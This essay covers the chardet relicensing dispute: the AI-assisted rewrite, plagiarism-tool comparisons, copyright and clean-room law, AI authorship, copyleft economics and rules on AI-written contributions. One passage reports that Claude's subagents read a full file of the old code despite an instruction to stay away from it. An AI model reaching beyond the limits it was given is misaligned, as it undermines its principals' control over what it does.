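Chardet guesses which encoding a text file uses so that other programs can read it correctly. An encoding assigns numbers to letters, and the same number can stand for different letters in different encodings. The number 233, for example, is "é" in the encoding that Windows uses for Western European languages and "й" in its Cyrillic encoding. Mark Pilgrim adapted chardet from Mozilla's code in 2006 and released it under the LGPL, a copyleft licence for libraries. A closed program may use an LGPL library, but anyone who distributes a changed version of the library must keep it under the LGPL. Pilgrim withdrew from the public internet in 2011, and Blanchard took over chardet in 2012.

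In *chardet rewrite controversy*, Blanchard gives two reasons for starting again. Python's developers considered adding chardet to the standard library, which comes with every copy of Python, in 2015, but chardet's LGPL licence ruled it out. The old design had also reached its limit, because each new language he added made it slower. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), version 7.0.0 came out on March 2 under the MIT licence and ran 41 times as fast as version 6.0.0. It kept the same name and functions, so most of the programs behind chardet's 130 million monthly downloads could adopt it as a routine update.

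Two days later Pilgrim reappeared and opened a complaint on the project's GitHub page. In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation*, Willison (2026) quotes him calling the change "an explicit violation of the LGPL". Pilgrim argued that the maintainers knew the old code too well to call the new version independent, and that using a "fancy code generator" gave them no extra rights. Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code well, but replied that it mattered only whether the new code copied it, and said he could measure this.

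### How similar the two versions are

Blanchard compared successive versions with JPlag, a tool that universities use to detect plagiarism. It looks for matching sequences in the code, ignoring names and layout. He also used a similar tool, Copydetect.

| Versions compared | JPlag, average | JPlag, highest | Copydetect, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.0 and 5.2.0 | 99.1% | 99.1% | 93.8% |
| 5.2.0 and 6.0.0 | 3.3% | 80.1% | 67.4% |
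| 6.0.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.04% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| 1.0 and 7.0.0 | 0.5% | 0.65% | 0% |

JPlag's average similarity scores can be misleading. Version 6.0.0 kept the detection code of 5.2.0, but the average fell to 3.3% because Blanchard had added a lot of other material. The highest score is a better guide, and it is still very low for version 7.0.0. JPlag's only matches there were routine setup code and a false positive. Copydetect also found a similar way of counting empty bytes and a table of equivalent encodings, which Blanchard attributes to the nature of the task.

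These tools would miss some kinds of copying. Corbet (2026) points out in *The relicensing of chardet* that a translation of chardet into the programming language Lisp would score very low, yet most people would say it derived from the original. The design of the two versions is therefore better evidence. The old chardet ran dozens of detectors at once, each with its own running score. The new one passes the text through 12 steps in sequence, and each step either identifies the encoding or rules out some candidates.

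Claude also saw more of the old code than Blanchard first suggested. In his reply to Pilgrim, he said he had started in an empty folder with no access to the old source and had told Claude not to base anything on it. The session records he later published show that Claude read at least five of the old files. Blanchard had pointed it to three of them, mainly for facts such as which languages use which encodings, and says he wrote nearly all of their contents.

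The most serious case came two days after Claude had finished the detection code. Its subagents, helpers that it starts for parts of a job, decided to check how some old settings worked and read all 567 lines of a central file. Blanchard had written 510 of them and Pilgrim 32. This could not have influenced the finished detection code, but it shows that an instruction alone does not keep an agent away from code it can reach.

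### What copyright protects, and what a clean room is for

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea. Anyone may write a program that guesses text encodings, even using the same general method as an existing one, but they may not copy someone else's code without permission. Protection can also extend to a program's detailed structure, so changing every name in copied code would not be enough to avoid infringement.

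American courts often separate the two with a test from *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992). A court first breaks the old program down into levels, from its overall purpose to its individual lines. It then removes whatever copyright does not protect, such as ideas, standard techniques and anything the task requires. Finally, it compares what is left with the new program. For chardet, the second step would remove the check that bytes form valid text, because any encoding detector needs it. Blanchard found that detectors from Google, IBM and Firefox rely on much the same techniques. A distinctive arrangement of Pilgrim's detectors might remain for the final comparison, but version 7.0.0 does not appear to contain one.

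A clean-room rewrite is a way to prove that no copying took place. One team studies the old program and writes a description of what it does. A second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new program from that description. If the two programs are alike in places, the second team can show that it did not have the original code to copy. Compaq used this method in 1982 to reproduce the basic software of IBM's personal computer.

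The law does not require a clean room. In the United States, a copyright owner has to show that the other side had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar. Blanchard clearly had access, so a case would depend on similarity. He cites *Sony v. Connectix*, in which Connectix copied Sony's code while developing its own product but won because the finished product contained none of it.

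Using a model makes the separation harder. Blanchard asked Claude to describe the old chardet from memory. It explained the design in detail but left out several detectors, got a formula wrong and invented names that are not in the code. Claude had evidently learned a lot about chardet in training, though not well enough to recite it reliably. So for any popular open source library, a model cannot serve as the second team that has never seen the code. It may also reproduce a memorised passage without its user noticing. *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026), a guide from the Free Software Foundation Europe, states that not knowing is no defence and that liability generally falls on whoever distributes the code.

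### Lawyers' opinions and the outcome so far

Richard Fontana, the Red Hat lawyer who criticised the OpenMDW licence, helped write version 3 of the LGPL. He saw no basis for requiring chardet 7.0.0 to use the LGPL, since nobody had identified any protected material from the old versions in it. In *The Chardet Controversy*, Meeker, a lawyer, says she thinks Fontana is probably right. Bradley Kühn, posting as bkuhn, said that the Software Freedom Conservancy was analysing the case, that this would take a long time, and that commercial users of chardet should meanwhile call their lawyers. No court had ruled on an AI-assisted rewrite when Blanchard published his account.

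Many people objected more to the name than to the code. ShiftMag's *License Laundering and the Death of Clean Room* argues that an independent program should have its own identity, and that the value lay in the trust attached to the old name. Blanchard answers that most users would never have received the faster version under a new name. Meeker treats this as a trademark question and suggests Blanchard may effectively control the name after 12 years of work. Such control would protect his right to use the name, but would not resolve the complaint that people who had chosen an LGPL library received something else in an update.

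On March 24 Blanchard changed the licence again, to 0BSD, which lets people do anything with the code without having to credit the author. According to chardet's *Changelog* (2026), the change also applies to all earlier 7.x releases.

The projects that package software for Linux users have mostly stayed with the old version. Beasley (2026) told the legal mailing list of Fedora, a version of Linux, that he could keep chardet at 6.0.0 for quite a while. In April, *python3-chardet* (Wang, 2026) proposed the new version to Yocto, a project for building Linux into devices. Alexander Kanavin, a Yocto developer, replied that Debian and Fedora were both avoiding it and that the rewrite had "backfired". Yocto rejected another proposal, also titled *python3-chardet* (Anavi, 2026), in July. Blanchard's rewrite is faster and has a permissive licence, but Kanavin thought the effort would fail unless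 Python's developers accepted chardet into the standard library.

### Who owns code that a model wrote

The US Copyright Office holds that only a human can be an author, and reaffirmed this in a January 2025 report on AI. A person who writes a prompt supplies ideas, while the model determines their expression. The same prompt can produce different results each time, which the Office regards as a sign that the user does not control the expression. Revising a prompt many times does not change this, because copyright protects original expression, not effort. FOSS Force compares the user to someone who asks a portrait painter for a smaller nose, which does not make them a co-painter.

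European courts have reasoned similarly. In 2023 a court in Prague held that a prompt alone did not generally make someone the author of an AI-generated image. More recently, a court in Munich dismissed a claim over three AI-generated logos, but accepted that repeated prompting might sometimes let a person's own creative choices show in the result. United Kingdom law instead treats whoever made the arrangements for a computer-generated work as its author. Nobody has tested this rule in court on the output of a language model. If it applies, the same code could have a copyright owner in the United Kingdom but not in the United States.

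Most programs mix human and machine work. When the Copyright Office reviewed a comic book with AI-generated pictures, it protected the author's text and her arrangement of text and pictures, but not the individual pictures. The FSFE applies the same reasoning to software. Suppose a model wrote 8,000 lines of a program, and a person wrote the other 2,000 and designed the structure. The person would own the 2,000 lines and probably the overall arrangement, while anyone could copy the model's lines piece by piece.

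A licence is permission from someone who could otherwise refuse it. If nobody owns the code, everyone may already copy it, and nobody can attach conditions. *Relicensing with AI-assisted rewrite* (2026) argues that the MIT licence on chardet fails either way. If the new code derives from the old, it violates the LGPL, and if a machine created it independently, there may be no copyright to license. A possible lack of copyright matters little to Blanchard in practice, since he wants people to use the code freely and 0BSD has no conditions for him to enforce. Someone who releases AI-written code under the GPL has much more to lose, because if the code has no copyright, a company could take it, change it and keep the changes secret.

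Blanchard writes that having Claude generate the code kept his own memory of the old version out of it. This helps to show that the new code is independent, but the more of the expression he attributes to Claude, the less of it he can own.

### Copyleft when a rewrite takes days

Rewriting a program to escape its licence was always possible, but it usually cost more than complying. Some companies make money from this difference by publishing a program under the GPL and selling a separate licence to customers who want to keep their changes private.

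If a rewrite takes two engineers six months at $15,000 a month each, it costs $180,000, so a customer may well pay $50,000 a year for a licence instead. If one engineer with an agent can do it in a week for about $4,000, the customer has much less reason to pay. But somebody also has to maintain the rewritten version. At two days a month, that would cost about $17,000 a year, far more than the rewrite itself. Meeker similarly argues that maintaining a separate version nearly always costs more than complying with the licence. Copyleft would then lose most of its force for small, finished libraries but keep more of it for large programs that change every week. Chardet was unusual because its maintainer did the rewrite himself, so he did not have to keep up with anyone else's version.

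The programmer Armin Ronacher argues that copyleft depends on this kind of friction, and he had himself begun to reimplement a GPL library because of its licence. As a defence, maintainers have considered publishing their code but keeping the test suite private. Tests specify exactly what a program should do in thousands of cases, so an AI agent can keep revising a rewrite until it passes every test. The plan for the new chardet began with the tests, and Blanchard measured the new version's accuracy on 2,179 files.

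Private tests would slow a rewrite down but probably not stop one. Ronacher thinks agents can easily rewrite open code with or without the tests. An agent can run the old program on many inputs, record the outputs and use those as tests. Keeping tests private would also stop honest contributors from checking that their changes had broken nothing.

The maintainer of Remind, a calendar program, took a stance against AI to prevent such rewriting, but admitted in a comment under Corbet's article to knowing no legal and effective way to do so. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that Asahi Linux, which runs Linux on Apple's recent computers, moved from the MIT licence to the GPL in November after discovering AI-assisted relicensing. The GPL gives the project a stronger claim against people who copy its code, but no claim against a rewrite that a court considers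 independent. Wisniewski (2026), in *AI Is Destorying the Creative Commons*, says he now has every incentive not to share his work at all.

Closed software can be rewritten with AI too. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, 2026) describes ArtCraft, a set of free programs that imitate seven of Adobe's. Its developer reportedly built them with Claude Opus 5.5, which had been available for only about two weeks. He says he worked from published specifications and from observing what Adobe's programs do, although nobody has yet verified this. If he did, ArtCraft is closer to a real clean-room rewrite than chardet was, because Adobe's source code is not public. Free software grew partly through this kind of rewriting, since the GNU Project began by reproducing Unix. By making rewriting easier, AI weakens the licences that keep free software free, but it also gives people free replacements for programs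 they used to rent.

### An economic model of open source with coding agents

Agents may harm a library by using it on people's behalf, even if nobody rewrites it. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models this effect mathematically. "Vibe coding" means describing a program to an agent and letting it choose and combine the parts.

In the model, a developer commits resources to creating a package before knowing how good it will be. They then publish it only if the expected reward justifies packaging, documenting and maintaining it. The reward may be money, reputation or job offers, but it comes only from people who use the package directly, for example by reading its documentation or reporting faults, and not from people who use it through an agent.

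Users choose a package and then decide whether to use it directly or through an agent. If *z* is how productive the agent is compared with direct use, the share of users who choose the agent is

*v* = *z*^θ / (1 + *z*^θ)

where θ measures how readily people switch between the two. Koren and colleagues illustrate this with θ = 3.5, which means that a small improvement in agents moves many users at once.

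The number of published packages is proportional to the average reward per user divided by the cost of publishing. If only direct users bring a reward, the number falls to 1 − *v* of its former level. The remaining packages are more useful, because people can choose the agent when it suits them better, but there are fewer to choose from. Together, these two effects change the value that users get by a factor of

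(1 − *v*)^(1/σ − 1/θ)

where σ measures how readily users swap one package for another. The table uses σ = 2 as an illustration and leaves out changes in the average quality of packages.

| Agent's productivity, with direct use as 1 | Users who choose the agent | Packages still published | Value to users, compared with no agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31% | 69% | 92% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 86% |
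| 1.25 | 69% | 31% | 78% |
| 2 | 92% | 8% | 58% |

Better agents thus leave users worse off. Average quality also falls, because having fewer packages makes new software more expensive to develop, so fewer developers start projects. The result assumes that people switch between direct use and agents more readily than between packages (θ > σ). If the reverse were true, the exponent would be negative and users would gain. Koren and colleagues consider their assumption plausible because programmers took up agents so quickly. They also find that quality and value to users rise if only developers use agents and everyone else still deals with projects directly.

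Their evidence mostly concerns attention. Within six months, access to ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, by about 25% compared with similar sites whose users had little access to it. Downloads of Tailwind, whose loss of income London described, kept rising while public questions about it declined. These figures support the claim that people can use a project more while engaging with it less. They do not show that developers have published fewer packages as a result, which is the model's main prediction.

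The assumption about rewards is also too strict for some projects. Koren and colleagues cite an estimate that large enterprises accounted for 69% of spending on open source services in 2022. A bank that pays for a support contract may keep paying even when its programmers have agents read the documentation for them. A small project that finds customers through its website fits the model much better.

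### Evidence that agents also help maintainers

Data on contributions so far suggest the opposite. Koren and colleagues cite research on 170,000 GitHub developers, which found that adopting AI was associated with a 3.6% increase in code contributions per quarter. That research ends in 2024, before agents could work alone for hours. The steep rise in changes that agents propose on GitHub is more recent. Neither finding measures the number of new projects that other people rely on, and a maintainer may regard a large number of proposals as a burden.

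Chardet is better evidence that agents can make maintenance less time-consuming. Blanchard works on it in his spare time, and major versions used to come years apart. He estimates that rewriting it by hand would have taken months at best. By April 21, seven weeks after version 7.0.0, he had reached version 7.4.3 and made the library recognise more than 40 kinds of file that are not plain text. But some faults in the parts meant to keep old programs working took weeks to fix, and a newcomer without his 12 years' experience of the library might not have noticed them.

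Easier maintenance can offset much of the loss in the model. The number of packages depends on the reward divided by the cost of publishing, so if agents halve both, the number stays the same, but fewer developers would start projects and average quality would still fall. Koren and colleagues keep the cost of publishing fixed when they introduce agents, although for many volunteers agents reduce this cost the most. Whether this cost falls in practice depends partly on how much time maintainers spend checking other people's AI-written contributions.

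### Rules on AI-written contributions

OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its strict security, does not accept such code, according to a participant in the discussion that Beasley began. The project cannot be sure which licence will eventually apply to the code, so it does not want to redistribute it. Ghostty's rule that existing participants must vouch for newcomers addresses the quality of contributions, not who owns them.

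The Software Freedom Conservancy recommends that contributors disclose which AI system they used, its version and how it helped, in a machine-readable form. The FSFE adds that developers should document their own work, such as the code they wrote and how they arranged the parts.

All these rules rely on contributors' honesty, because nobody can reliably tell whether a person or a model wrote a line of code. A ban is simple to state, but it gives contributors a reason to hide their use of AI, so maintainers may accept the same code without knowing its origin. Disclosure takes more work but is more useful to a copyleft project, which needs to know how much of its code has a human author before it tries to enforce its licence.
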